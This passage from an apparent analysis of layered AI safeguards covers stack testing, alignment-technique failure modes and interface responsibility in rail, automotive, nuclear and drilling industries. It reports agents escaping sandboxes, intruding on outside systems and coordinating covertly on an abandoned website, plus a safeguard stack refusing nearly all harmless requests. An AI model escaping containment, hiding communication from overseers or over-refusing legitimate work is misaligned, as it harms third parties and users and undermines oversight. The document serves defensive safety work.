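| Harmless requests refused, all seven safeguards | 60% | 83% |

Multiplying the six safeguards' individual rates would have predicted about 14%, which is too low partly because it counts the model's own refusals six times. Even the more careful prediction was ten points too low. The six safeguards together did better than the best of them, at 65%, but none of the four assembled pairs did better than its stronger member. For all seven safeguards, the difference between prediction and measurement was too small to be meaningful.

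The refusals are the clearest evidence that layers interact. The assembled stack refused 23 of 100 harmless requests that no safeguard had refused on its own. Two of the safeguards change the model's input, so the others were no longer operating under the conditions the researchers had tested them in. On a second set of harmless requests, the stack refused 398 of 400, which would make it useless as a product.

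The study's models are small and old by current standards, and its attacks used single messages, not agents. The direction of the error may not be reliable either. In the earlier version, the separate tests predicted that 19% of attacks would get past the six safeguards, but a direct attack found nothing that worked. The two versions agree only that testing safeguards separately doesn't predict how they perform together, which is more useful for a developer to know than the direction of the error.

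### Failures that training methods share

Some shared failures are currently impossible to measure because they are too rare or depend on models that are too advanced. Dung and Mai's theoretical comparison of seven alignment techniques is a useful starting point for these failures. The techniques mostly belong to the safety-training layer because they aim to make the model itself safe.

Three of the cheapest techniques train a model on human ratings, on AI ratings, or on guidance from a weaker supervisor. According to Dung and Mai, the same five conditions could defeat all three:

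- The model's abilities advance very far or very suddenly.
- The model starts pretending to be aligned early in training.
- Narrow training on something harmful makes the model behave badly in general.
- Checking a task is about as hard as doing it.
- The model generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way.

Using all three techniques together removes none of these conditions, much as adding similar layers does nothing about a gap.

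Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, while representation engineering adjusts a model's internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's ratings, dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. It threatens six of the seven techniques overall, so it comes closest in their analysis to a condition that no layer covers.

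The ratings are useful for choosing research, but they can't be used to calculate a joint miss rate, because a cross means a "non-negligible chance" of failure, which could be 1% or 90%. Some ratings are also debatable. The table shows no problem with deception or collusion for the technique of iterated amplification, but the accompanying text says it may be prone to both. No one has shown that debate works well enough in a state-of-the-art system to be worth combining with other techniques.

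### Can an extra layer make a stack less safe?

Layers take time and money to build, and adding more can make a system worse. OscarD (2025) argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that each new layer makes the system harder to understand and creates new interactions for an attacker to exploit. A capable attacker may also get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort, in which case one very strong layer would be a better investment.

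The refusals in Alotaibi and colleagues' study support the point about interactions. False confidence is an older concern. ASIS International's *lessons for layering* (2010) describes a driver who left a truck unlocked with the keys in the ignition, assuming that its GPS tracker would stop thieves. The tracker may have worked perfectly, but relying on it made the truck easier to steal. This is one anecdote, but developers make a similar trade-off when they switch off classifiers because they trust a sandbox.

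A little false confidence can cancel the benefit of a redundant layer. In the earlier formula, the fourth layer reduced the joint miss rate from 1.10% to 1.01%. If staff skip a check because they have that layer, and the gap grows from 1% to just over 1.09% of harmful cases, the stack misses more harmful cases than it did with three layers. But if the new layer catches 90% of harmful cases whether or not they fall in the gap, the joint rate drops to 0.11%. The case against extra layers is therefore strong only for layers that share the existing gap.

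Commenting on OscarD's post, zeshen objected that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a good one is rarely perfect, not to justify weak barriers. OscarD replied that budgets are limited, so someone has to choose between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. Both points are fair, and the choice depends on measurements that few developers publish.

Redundancy also still has value when failures are correlated. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Out of a million test inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these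 failures traced back to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Yet a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. If the programs had failed independently at the average rate, the vote would have failed less than once per million. So redundancy reduced failures about threefold instead of several-hundredfold. A threefold reduction may well be worth having, as long as nobody plans around the larger figure.

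### A test plan for the assembled stack

Testers should decide what counts as a stop before seeing any results. A blocked action counts, but a warning that lets the action continue doesn't. A request for human review counts only if the test includes the human and the person acts in time.

The test cases should come from real use where possible. The set should also include at least one case for each row of the assumption register, written so that the row's assumption is false. Otherwise the test may leave out the gap it is supposed to find. Harmless cases are also needed, because a stack that refuses everything would have a miss rate of zero.

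Testers should then run every layer on every harmful case, including those that an earlier layer blocked. Ordinary production logs can't provide all of these results, because later layers never receive what earlier ones block. Running the same cases with no safeguards shows which ones the model would have refused anyway.

Joint misses are rare in a good stack, so small tests are weak evidence. Two of 560 dangerous actions got past all five of Yang's layers, which is compatible with a true joint miss rate anywhere from about 0.04% to 1.3%. To have 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 representative harmful cases with no joint misses.

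Somebody should read each joint miss, ask what the layers had in common, and record the answer in the register. The layers may all have relied on the same false statement, or none of them may have received the information they needed. If the case was simply hard, the remedy is a better layer or a stricter limit on what the agent can do.

The labels need checking too. In Alotaibi and colleagues' study, the AI grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader found that 167 of these were successful attacks. Counting the ungraded responses as safe would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

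Testers should next switch off one layer at a time, but only in a replica with invented data and credentials that work nowhere else. The table shows why this test is useful by comparing three independent layers with three that share a 1% gap. In both stacks, each layer alone misses 10.9%.

| Layers switched on | Harmful cases let through per 10,000, no gap | Harmful cases let through per 10,000, 1% gap |
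|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| Any two | 119 | 199 |
| All three | 13 | 110 |

A tester who runs one layer at a time can't tell the stacks apart. Switching off one of the three layers increases misses about ninefold in the stack without a gap, but less than doubles them in the stack with the gap. A smaller increase than the product rule predicts is a sign that the layers share a blind spot. If switching off a layer changes nothing, that layer may be redundant or may never have been working.

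Because these runs are reduced-safeguard evaluations, before each one an engineer or a script should try to reach an outside address from the test machine and confirm that the attempt fails. The check must also cover attempts through package stores and any other approved service that could relay traffic. If any attempt succeeds, the run shouldn't start. An alarm on unexpected connections should stay on during the run.

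The sandbox has to be tested differently, because nobody should switch off containment around a live agent. Testers can instead feed recorded actions to the other layers and see which actions they would have stopped. This is safe, but like OpenAI's replays of its own incident, it can't show what an agent would have tried after being blocked.

Another useful test is to make one shared assumption false while leaving every layer on. For example, testers can write in the prompt that the machine is offline but provide a simulated internet in the replica. Switching off layers one at a time would not reveal that several of them rely on the prompt being accurate.

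After that, skilled people authorized to attack the replica should try to get past the complete stack, with enough time to adapt. Their results belong in a separate column from the fixed-case results, along with how many people took part and how long they worked.

Testers should run each configuration several times. On the second, more cautious model that Alotaibi and colleagues tested, two runs of the attack supported a clear conclusion about the safeguards, but a third overturned it.

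The whole test needs repeating after any change to a model, prompt, rule set, threshold, network setting or supplier. Some of these changes happen without notice. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus, but a different version answered 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those 50 the only sign was a field recording which model had replied. Versions can also perform very differently. The Claude Sonnet version in Yang's main test missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while an older version missed 21 but raised many more false alarms. Testers should therefore record which model answered each call rather than which one they requested.

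A fixed set of cases is useful for comparing versions, but developers gradually adjust their layers to it. Yang's rule layer missed 6.1% of dangerous actions in a set that its developers had used to find and fix missing rules. On the cloud actions, which they had not used this way, it missed 52.9%. Each round of testing therefore needs some cases that the developers have never seen.

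## How other safety-critical industries assign responsibility for interfaces

Testing the assembled stack can reveal a gap between layers, but it doesn't determine who is responsible for closing it. Responsibility is hardest to assign when the layers belong to different companies, as they did in the Claude tests. Railways, carmakers, chemical plants, drilling companies and nuclear operators have dealt with similar problems for decades, and each industry has a standard document for them. Some of these documents record what one company relies on another to do, while others are meant to show that one safeguard doesn't depend on another.

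| Industry and document | Who writes it | Who accepts it | Evidence required | When something changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail: hazard record | The company making the change, with its partners | Whoever takes on the hazard, and everyone else concerned | The receiver's own evaluation, and proof that the safety measures are in place | A broken assumption counts as a change and needs assessing |
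| Cars: development interface agreement | Carmaker and supplier together | Both | Agreed documents and reviews, and an assessment of the supplier | Both sides assess the effect and update the agreement |
| Process plants: layer of protection analysis | A team at the plant | The plant's management, subject to inspection | Proof that each layer works and is independent, with test records | The plant reviews the change before making it |
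| Offshore drilling: bridging document | Operator and drilling contractor | Both, before work starts | The contractor's safety record and written work practices | The operator reviews changes to equipment, procedures and staff |
| Nuclear: safety analysis report | The company running the plant | The regulator | Analysis of faults and of hazards such as fire and flooding | The company evaluates the change, and larger ones need the regulator's approval |

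### Rail: passing a hazard to another company

On European railways, separate companies may own the track, run the trains and build the equipment. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) makes the company proposing a change (the "proposer") responsible for managing the risks, including those its suppliers introduce. The proposer first writes down who will do what. Companies that share an interface must then identify and manage its hazards together. If they can't agree, the proposer must find a solution, but it can't give anyone a safety requirement outside their control.

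When safety depends on a measure that a company can't carry out itself, the company can transfer the hazard to another company that agrees to take it. The hazard stays open in the sender's record until the receiver has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has accepted the solution. A manufacturer therefore can't close a hazard just by printing a warning in the manual.

Application conditions are the conditions under which a supplier's equipment is safe to connect to the rest of the railway. Suppliers also have to pass these on to whoever has to show that the connection is safe.

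For changes important enough to need the full process, an independent assessor examines both the method and the results. The assessor may work for the proposer's own company if it meets the independence rules. The proposer can disagree with the assessor's conclusions but must justify this in writing. The proposer then signs a declaration that all identified hazards are controlled to an acceptable level.

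### One hazard from discovery to acceptance

A train's onboard computer can work out speed from how fast the wheels turn and how wide they are. Wheels wear down and staff eventually replace them, so someone has to keep the stored diameter up to date. Suppose staff fit new wheels of 920 mm but the computer still has the old figure of 850 mm. When the train is travelling at 160 km/h, the computer calculates

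160 × 850 ÷ 920 ≈ 148 km/h

When a train's driver and automatic brakes rely on the same speed reading, an error in it affects both. *Collection of examples of risk assessments and of some possible tools* (2022), published by the EU's rail agency, ERA, notes this common cause in a similar system. If the computer underestimates the speed, neither the driver nor the automatic protection will detect that the train is going too fast.

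The same collection includes a manufacturer's hazard record with an entry for the wheel diameter. The entry and the regulation together show how the hazard changes hands:

1. **Discovery.** In a HAZOP study, the manufacturer finds that maintenance staff might not update the diameter. The system could then allow too high a speed and assume that the train can brake later than it safely can.
2. **Division.** The manufacturer keeps the part it controls, which is the risk of a mistake in its own procedure for preparing and loading the data. It can't control the maintenance depot, so it exports the rest to the train operator.
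3. **Request.** It asks the operator for a procedure for measuring the wheels and another for regularly updating the stored figure.
4. **Reply.** The operator evaluates the risk and names the maintenance procedures it will follow, including one for updating the diameter at defined intervals.
5. **Transfer.** The manufacturer marks the hazard as "controlled" and exported, with a reference to the operator's reply. The operator enters the hazard in its own record and manages it for as long as the equipment is in use.
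6. **Acceptance.** The assessor reports on the whole change, and the proposer signs the declaration.

The reply in this example doesn't give the interval between updates or show that anyone has measured a wheel. The regulation requires evidence that each safety requirement has been met, so a good assessor would ask for the measurement records.

The hazard can also reopen. Under ERA's (2022) guide to the method, an assumption or restriction that no longer holds counts as a change, so an operator that stopped measuring its wheels would have to assess the consequences as if it had altered the equipment. Anyone involved who finds a safety measure inadequate must notify the proposer, who informs the company responsible for the measure. That company must then warn everyone affected, including any users of the same measure that it knows of in other systems.

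ERA wrote the guide and the examples for an earlier version of the regulation, but its page on the *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment* still offers them as guidance for the current version.

### What happens to the rail rules in practice

The full process applies only to "significant" changes, and in most cases the proposer decides which changes those are. The proposer considers the worst credible outcome, how new and complex the change is, and how easily it could monitor or reverse the change. It must also consider earlier small changes together, so that it can't avoid the process by splitting a large change into pieces.

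*Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review* (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025), ERA's assessment of the rules, reports that companies classify fewer than 5% of changes as significant. Companies often concentrate on showing that a change isn't significant instead of assessing its risks properly, partly because the full process takes time and money. The 5% figure comes from a 2017 survey with few respondents, and many changes to a railway are minor. But ERA, which has issued more than 200 safety certificates since 2019, considers the survey's conclusions still mostly valid.

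Michiels and Spanhoff also found that most companies struggle to understand and apply the method. It isn't always clear whether a company should demonstrate safe integration for a component, a subsystem or the whole railway. CER, a group representing railway companies, complained that assessors' reports often focus on whether the proposer followed the method correctly and include too little about the results. The regulation is being revised, but in April 2026 *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, noted that the updated version had yet to appear.

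So a legal duty to manage interfaces doesn't guarantee that companies do it well. The transfer rule is still valuable because when the receiver doesn't respond, the hazard visibly remains open.

### Cars: agreements with suppliers

A driver-assistance system may combine a camera, a radar, brakes and an engine controller from several suppliers. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, has a clause on "interfaces within distributed developments", which the second edition keeps (ISO, 2018). The carmaker and each supplier record their arrangements in a development interface agreement.

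*Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* (Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, 2018) describes what a carmaker and a supplier settle in a development interface agreement. They decide who is responsible for each document, when and how they will exchange it, and how thoroughly the other side will review it. The supplier may send a full document or only let the carmaker read it on site. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, adds that each side names a safety manager, and that the agreement includes the safety targets and the departments or people responsible for each activity.

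The carmaker also appoints a team to assess the supplier's work and recommend accepting it, accepting it with conditions or rejecting it. Frese and colleagues, some of whom work at or with Ford, advise the team to concentrate on engineering documents rather than presentations. For every safety requirement the carmaker sends, the team should check that the supplier's version means the same thing, so that any misunderstanding can be found before anyone builds on it.

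The standard doesn't prescribe how to divide technical responsibility, because projects differ too much. Two companies can therefore agree on every document and deadline and still not mention that one relies on the other to keep a network closed. Frese and colleagues had used their improved process only in pilot projects, and they don't report whether it reduced safety defects.

### Parts built for an unknown vehicle

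A supplier may design part of a chip without a particular vehicle in mind, years before a carmaker decides how to use it. ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context. According to Semiconductor Engineering, this means the supplier doesn't fully know the final application when it delivers the part.

The supplier has to guess what the vehicle will require and record these guesses as assumptions of use. For example, it might assume that another component will restart the chip within a certain time if the chip stops responding. The company that installs the part in a vehicle has to check each assumption. If one doesn't hold, somebody must change the part or the vehicle, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

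Kurt Schuler of Arteris IP, a chip-design supplier, explains in Embedded Computing Design's *Managing functional safety in complex automotive supply chains* that his company can't tell in advance which safety goals the finished system will have, so it has to document its assumptions. He sees the interface agreement as primarily an agreement about these assumptions. He is describing his own company's practice, but the point applies to any supplier that designs parts without knowing the finished system's safety goals. If the customer hasn't agreed to the assumptions, listing them shows only that the supplier considered the problem.

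### Process plants: earning credit for a layer

Chemical plants often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether they have enough safeguards. The analyst estimates how often something will go wrong and multiplies this by the chance that each protective layer fails.

Suppose a faulty control system would overfill a tank once every ten years. An operator who hears an alarm fails to stop the flow one time in ten, and an automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows about

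0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year

or once in 10,000 years.

The calculation works only if the layers are independent of the original fault and of each other, so the analyst can't count every safeguard. Primatech, a safety consultancy, says an independent protection layer must at minimum be effective (it prevents the harm when it works as designed), independent, and auditable (someone can confirm that it still works). A safeguard that meets these tests for one accident may not meet them for another.

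In the example, the alarm might use the same level sensor as the control system. If a fault in that sensor caused the overfilling, the alarm wouldn't sound and the operator wouldn't know to act. The analyst would have to leave the operator out of the calculation, and the estimate would rise to 0.1 × 0.01, or once in 1,000 years. With the beta factor, analysts give partial credit to layers that sometimes fail together, while in simple LOPA they give none. Simple LOPA is cruder, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate how much the layers overlap.

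The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is cautious about using layer of protection analysis (LOPA) where people are one of the layers. In slides on human factors, HSE (2016) points out that the same operators may both run the process and respond when it goes wrong, which makes it hard to show that the two roles are independent. It also considers LOPA poorly suited to complex systems, because too many of their failures depend on one another.

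### Nuclear plants: independence between levels

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) design requirements for nuclear plants describe five levels of defence. The first four, in order, prevent faults, control them, contain accidents and limit the damage from severe accidents. The fifth is the emergency response outside the plant. The levels must be independent only "as far as is practicable", because they share a site, a workforce and often some equipment.

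The company that wants to run the plant has to make the case for this independence in its safety analysis and get the regulator to accept it. The analysis has to cover more than individual equipment faults, because a fire or flood may damage several levels at once. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, several safeguards that had seemed separate all depended on the site staying dry. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment needed to distribute backup power.

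In the United States, the operator of a nuclear plant can make some changes without the regulator's prior approval, but must keep a written evaluation. The operator needs approval for any change that would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident or could cause a new type of accident. This is stricter than the railway test in one useful way, because the operator must answer a fixed list of questions rather than weigh several general criteria.

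### Offshore drilling: joining two safety systems

An oil company usually hires a drilling contractor that brings its own rig, crew and safety procedures. The contractor's procedures may conflict with the oil company's on who controls the well in an emergency or when to stop work. A bridging document is supposed to settle such conflicts before drilling begins.

US rules adopted after the Deepwater Horizon disaster require an offshore operator to evaluate its contractor's safety record and make sure the contractor has its work practices in writing. The two companies must document their agreement on safety policies before work starts. The operator's procedures for managing change must cover new contractor staff as well as new equipment.

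In 2010, BP and Transocean, the contractor on the Deepwater Horizon, already had a bridging document for the interface between the two companies. The US Chemical Safety Board found that it dealt with six personal-safety matters, such as the height at which workers needed fall protection. It didn't address loss of well control, which caused the explosion that killed 11 people.

### Mars Climate Orbiter: a correct specification that nobody enforced

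Teams can also fail to follow an interface document that contains the right requirement. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999 because two teams used different units, although the interface document specified which units to use (NASA, *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report*, 1999).

Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft and operated it from Colorado, while navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California calculated its path. The spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to correct the spin of the wheels that kept it pointed correctly. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course. Lockheed Martin's ground software calculated the size of each push and sent the navigators the results in a file.

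The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software produced pound-seconds. One pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated every push by that factor. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, so the small errors accumulated over the nine-month flight. The spacecraft should have passed about 226 km above Mars. The investigators estimated that it came within 57 km, below the minimum survivable altitude of about 80 km.

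Several checks could have found the mistake:

- **Testing before launch.** The team didn't adequately test the ground software against the interface specification from end to end. The board found that the verification process as a whole had neglected ground software.
- **Using the file in flight.** For the first four months, formatting and other errors made the files unusable. The navigators relied on emails from the contractor and their own calculations, which delayed any comparison.
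- **Comparing results.** Soon after the files became usable in April 1999, the navigators noticed discrepancies. They discussed them by email instead of entering them in the formal problem-reporting system, so nobody had to resolve them.
- **Correcting the course.** As the spacecraft approached Mars, the estimates of its altitude kept falling. The team discussed a final correction but didn't make it.

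The board named the unit error as the root cause but listed eight contributing causes, including poor communication and a navigation team that was too small and didn't know the spacecraft well. Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, blamed the agency's checks for missing the error more than he blamed the error itself. This seems right, since people will always make such mistakes and the specification already gave the correct units.

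The July repair of OpenAI's package store was similar in one respect. Staff had noticed the agents' message board weeks earlier, but nobody treated what they saw as an open problem that someone had to resolve before the tests resumed.

### Boeing 737 MAX: an assumption about pilots

The Mars navigators received wrong data despite a correct specification. With the Boeing 737 MAX, the assumption itself was wrong. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

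Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On both flights, a false reading triggered it repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It expected pilots to recognise and correct the problem, so it gave the hazard a lower severity rating, which made a single sensor seem acceptable. In effect, the pilots were a protective layer, but many of them didn't know MCAS existed because the flight manual didn't explain it.

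In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined the evidence for Boeing's assumption. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement but not the sensor fault that would cause it. A real fault also sets off other warnings, including a shaking control column and messages that speed and altitude readings disagree, so the test pilots faced a much clearer problem than the crews did. The board recommended that such assessments include all the alerts that might accompany a failure.

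An earlier warning had come from a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the US House Transportation Committee. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds.

Indonesia's official report on the first 737 MAX crash concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be incorrect. Following the accepted standard didn't protect the company from a false assumption in it.

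Review was also fragmented. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the certification documents didn't evaluate MCAS as an integrated function. Separate groups at the US Federal Aviation Administration had received information about it in pieces, which made its importance difficult to see. Each reviewer might have done their own part properly without anyone evaluating MCAS as a whole.

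The railway transfer rule might have helped, because airlines would have had to evaluate the hazard and agree that their pilots could control it. Some might have agreed without much thought, but they would at least have learned about MCAS. A careful evaluation would also have required a simulator test with the faulty sensor and all its warnings.

### What carries over to AI

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten risk-assessment techniques that other safety-critical industries use. It argues that AI companies should adopt such practices, but that these wouldn't be enough for catastrophic risks. The review covers finding and rating risks, and doesn't test whether interface agreements reduce accidents in AI.

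The railway rule on transferring hazards may be the easiest to adopt. Before the Claude tests, Anthropic could have recorded a model reaching real systems over the internet as a hazard. Irregular would then have had to describe how it prevented this, and the hazard would have stayed open until both companies agreed. Because Irregular sometimes provides internet access on purpose, a specific reply would probably have exposed the misunderstanding.

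The duty to warn other users would also help, since several laboratories used the same supplier. Irregular told OpenAI fairly quickly, but customers shouldn't have to rely on a supplier deciding to tell them.

A company that sells a general model is in much the same position as a car-parts supplier that writes assumptions of use, because it doesn't know whether a customer will use the model to summarise recipes or to manage a hospital's records. It can state what it assumed in its safety tests, such as that a person approves payments or that the model has no access to untrusted email. System cards already contain some of this information, but customers don't have to confirm that the assumptions hold. For risky uses, it would be a clear improvement if customers checked each assumption, as carmakers do.

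The tests for an independent protection layer are useful even without the arithmetic. Consider the safeguards in the Claude tests:

| Safeguard | Effective if it works? | Independent? | Did anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Yes | Mostly, since it didn't depend on the model's behaviour | Not well enough to find the open connection |
| Statement in the prompt that there was no internet | No, because it couldn't block anything | No, because it was true only if the sandbox was closed | No |
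| Safety training | Sometimes | No, because the model relied on the prompt | Yes, but not for this mixture of real and simulated systems |
| Classifiers | Probably | Partly | Not relevant, because they were off |

An analyst applying these tests strictly would have given no credit for any of the four until someone checked the sandbox, and would not have needed to estimate how likely Claude was to attack a real company.

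### The case against the comparison

The comparison is weaker for the AI model itself. Engineers can measure a train wheel's diameter and know how a wrong value affects the calculated speed. Nobody can specify as completely what a language model will do. A supplier might promise that its model will stay within the limits in a prompt, but Mythos 5 was much less likely to follow a reminder of those limits a few turns after reading it.

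The railway regulation defines a systematic failure as one that occurs repeatedly under particular inputs or conditions, which also describes a successful jailbreak well. To deal with such failures, engineers have to follow recognised methods for designing and checking the system, as well as measure how often parts break. AI developers have few equivalent methods for showing that training has removed a behaviour, so they depend more heavily on tests.

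Testing alone can't show that an AI system meets the levels of safety that other industries expect. The railway regulation sets a design target of no more than one failure per billion operating hours where an equipment failure could lead directly to an accident with many deaths. To support that figure with 95% confidence through testing alone, an AI developer would need about three billion representative hours without a failure. A million copies of a model could complete them in 125 days, but by then the developer may well have replaced the model. The result would also be little evidence of how the model behaves when an attacker chooses the inputs. Railway engineers don't rely on such tests, since they can calculate much of the risk from the known failure rates of parts.

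A railway can spend months assessing equipment that it will use for decades, but an AI company may change a model, prompt or classifier several times in those months. If every change required new signatures from every supplier, staff would soon approve changes without reading them or find reasons to call them insignificant. European railways already tend to call changes insignificant, even though their components change much more slowly.

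But AI companies can repeat some checks more easily than railways can, because software can run them. A script can try to open an outside connection before every test, whereas a railway has to send someone to measure a wheel. A company could let routine updates proceed if the automatic checks pass, and require a new agreement only when an update changes what the model can reach or which safeguards are active. It should also require one when tests show a sharp rise in the model's abilities. That last condition would have triggered a review of AISI's decision on open internet access. Companies would still need the railway rule about considering small changes together, because a series of exceptions that each look harmless can open a sandbox.

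The most serious objection to applying these methods to AI is that an AI system, unlike a worn train wheel, may look for gaps. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) treats the initial fault and the failure of each layer as separate events with stable probabilities. Multiplying historical failure rates would have greatly underestimated the danger from OpenAI's agents, because each failed attempt gave them information for the next one.

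This objection is right about the calculations, but it gives companies more reason to write down their assumptions. An agent can exploit an unguarded service even if the service's owner hasn't listed it, and the owner can't defend a boundary it has forgotten. Evidence that the boundary holds should instead come from people or systems trying to break it, as in computer security, and the design should assume that the model might behave badly. Nuclear and process engineers also protect plants against deliberate attack, but they rely less on accident statistics for that work.

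Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that established safety methods depend on a defined operating setting, which general-purpose models don't have. She proposes borrowing an idea from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which specifies the roads, weather and other conditions in which a car may drive itself. This would suit a hacking test or an office assistant, because a company can list the tools and data each may use, but it would be much harder to apply to a chatbot that millions of people use for anything they like.

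Older safety-critical industries have institutions that AI mostly lacks. A nuclear regulator can refuse a licence, and accident investigators have the authority to establish what happened. A bridging document is much easier to ignore if nobody outside the two companies reads it. BP and Boeing got interfaces badly wrong even under close regulation, so similar documents at AI companies, which face less outside scrutiny, deserve less trust until someone has tested them.

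The comparison therefore supports copying other industries' procedures for agreement, warning and review, but not applying their failure rates to AI. How the model learned its behaviour doesn't affect whether two companies understand a network connection the same way. An engineer can check the connection in minutes, and either company can refuse to start the test until the other has confirmed the result.

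## Assigning owners and authority to act in an AI stack

A quick network check prevents harm only if someone is responsible for running it and has the authority to delay the test if the check fails. A developer can settle most questions about responsibility and authority in advance by making six decisions about each run.

### Six decisions to make before a run

Every assumption needs an owner who can keep it true. If only the infrastructure team can change a firewall, someone on that team should own the assumption that it is closed, rather than a researcher who relies on it. The researcher should still agree to the wording and see the result of each check. The register should name a person and a deputy, because a message sent to a whole team at three in the morning may reach nobody.

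Switching a layer off for a test needs approval from someone other than the person who wants the results. The approval should record what the layer was stopping, what will stop it in the meantime, who tested the replacement, and when the permission expires. If nobody can name a replacement, the test has to be less dangerous, for example by using fewer agents or weaker tools.

An alert should reach someone who knows what normal behaviour looks like in that test and someone who knows what an intrusion looks like. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company now pages its safety, security and research teams for its most serious alerts. In June, this might have let the researchers and responders combine what they knew. But three teams can each wait for the others to act, so one person needs the final say.

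Anyone who receives such an alert should be able to stop the run without asking permission, because pausing by mistake wastes some computing time, while continuing by mistake can damage another company. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, responders are expected to pause anything they can't show to be a false alarm, which is the right default. On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause about five hours before responders began stopping the runs.

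Restarting should be harder than stopping, since there is usually time before a restart to consult more people, including whoever raised earlier warnings. Anthropic followed a sensible procedure in April, when faults in its training tasks were appearing faster than staff could deal with them. It froze changes to its production training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments, and required a new certification before any repaired environment could return to training. After a sandbox escape, the equivalent condition for restarting would be that a new escape attempt fails.

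Someone also has to tell affected outsiders, by a deadline that doesn't depend on how the company classifies the event. In a letter to OpenAI, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) described nearly 20,000 posts that researchers had found on an abandoned German website, which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used to communicate for weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI had treated this episode as misalignment but had handled the intrusion at Hugging Face through a traditional security response. OpenAI said there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web pointed out that the company had signed one, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

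An incident's category matters for the developer's internal work, but it makes little difference to someone whose website has been taken over by agents. A better rule is to notify everyone whose systems an agent used without permission, whichever team is handling the case.

### Three ways to arrange ownership

A company can give these decisions to one integrator, to pairs of owners who share each interface, or to a central safety body.

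| Arrangement | Main strength | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| One integrator for the whole stack | One person can see what several layers have in common, and can refuse to start | The integrator signs for layers they don't understand, or gives way to a deadline |
| Paired owners at each interface | People who know both sides agree on the exact wording | Nobody looks at an assumption that many layers share |
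| Central safety body | Every team follows the same rules, and the body is further from launch pressure | It hears about problems late, or can only advise |

Paired owners would have had the best chance of discovering that Anthropic and Irregular disagreed about the internet connection. But the number of pairs grows quickly. Six layers could have up to 15 interfaces (6 × 5 ÷ 2), and adding one shared service could create six more. Different pairs can also approve the same mistake. In the Claude tests, the owners of the prompt, the classifiers and the monitor could each have accepted that the sandbox was closed without noticing how much of the stack now depended on it.

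An integrator is better placed to notice this. The natural candidate is the person leading the evaluation, but that person also wants the results. An integrator employed by one company can't give orders to another, so the companies also need agreements with each other.

According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations to management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. Blumenthal asked when the committee learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. Those questions are worth asking about any central body, because one that learns of a problem after the restart can't prevent the next failure.

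Management can also reorganise a central body. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary, records that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. This may have moved the work closer to the people who build the models. But each transferred duty needs a new owner who has accepted it, or the reorganisation creates gaps.

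The strongest arrangement probably combines paired owners who agree on each interface, an integrator who can refuse to start a particular run, and a central body that sets the default rules and checks a sample of runs. A small company can give one person several of these roles, as long as nobody approves their own request to turn off a layer.

### What OpenAI changed after the summer

Under OpenAI's rule, the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity, and responders then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after the activity is first detected. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

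In August, the monitoring requirement covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra with tools after deciding on 7 August that the model might have critical cyber abilities. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Whoever controls that budget can weaken the monitoring without switching it off, so cutting its coverage should require the same approval as removing a safeguard.

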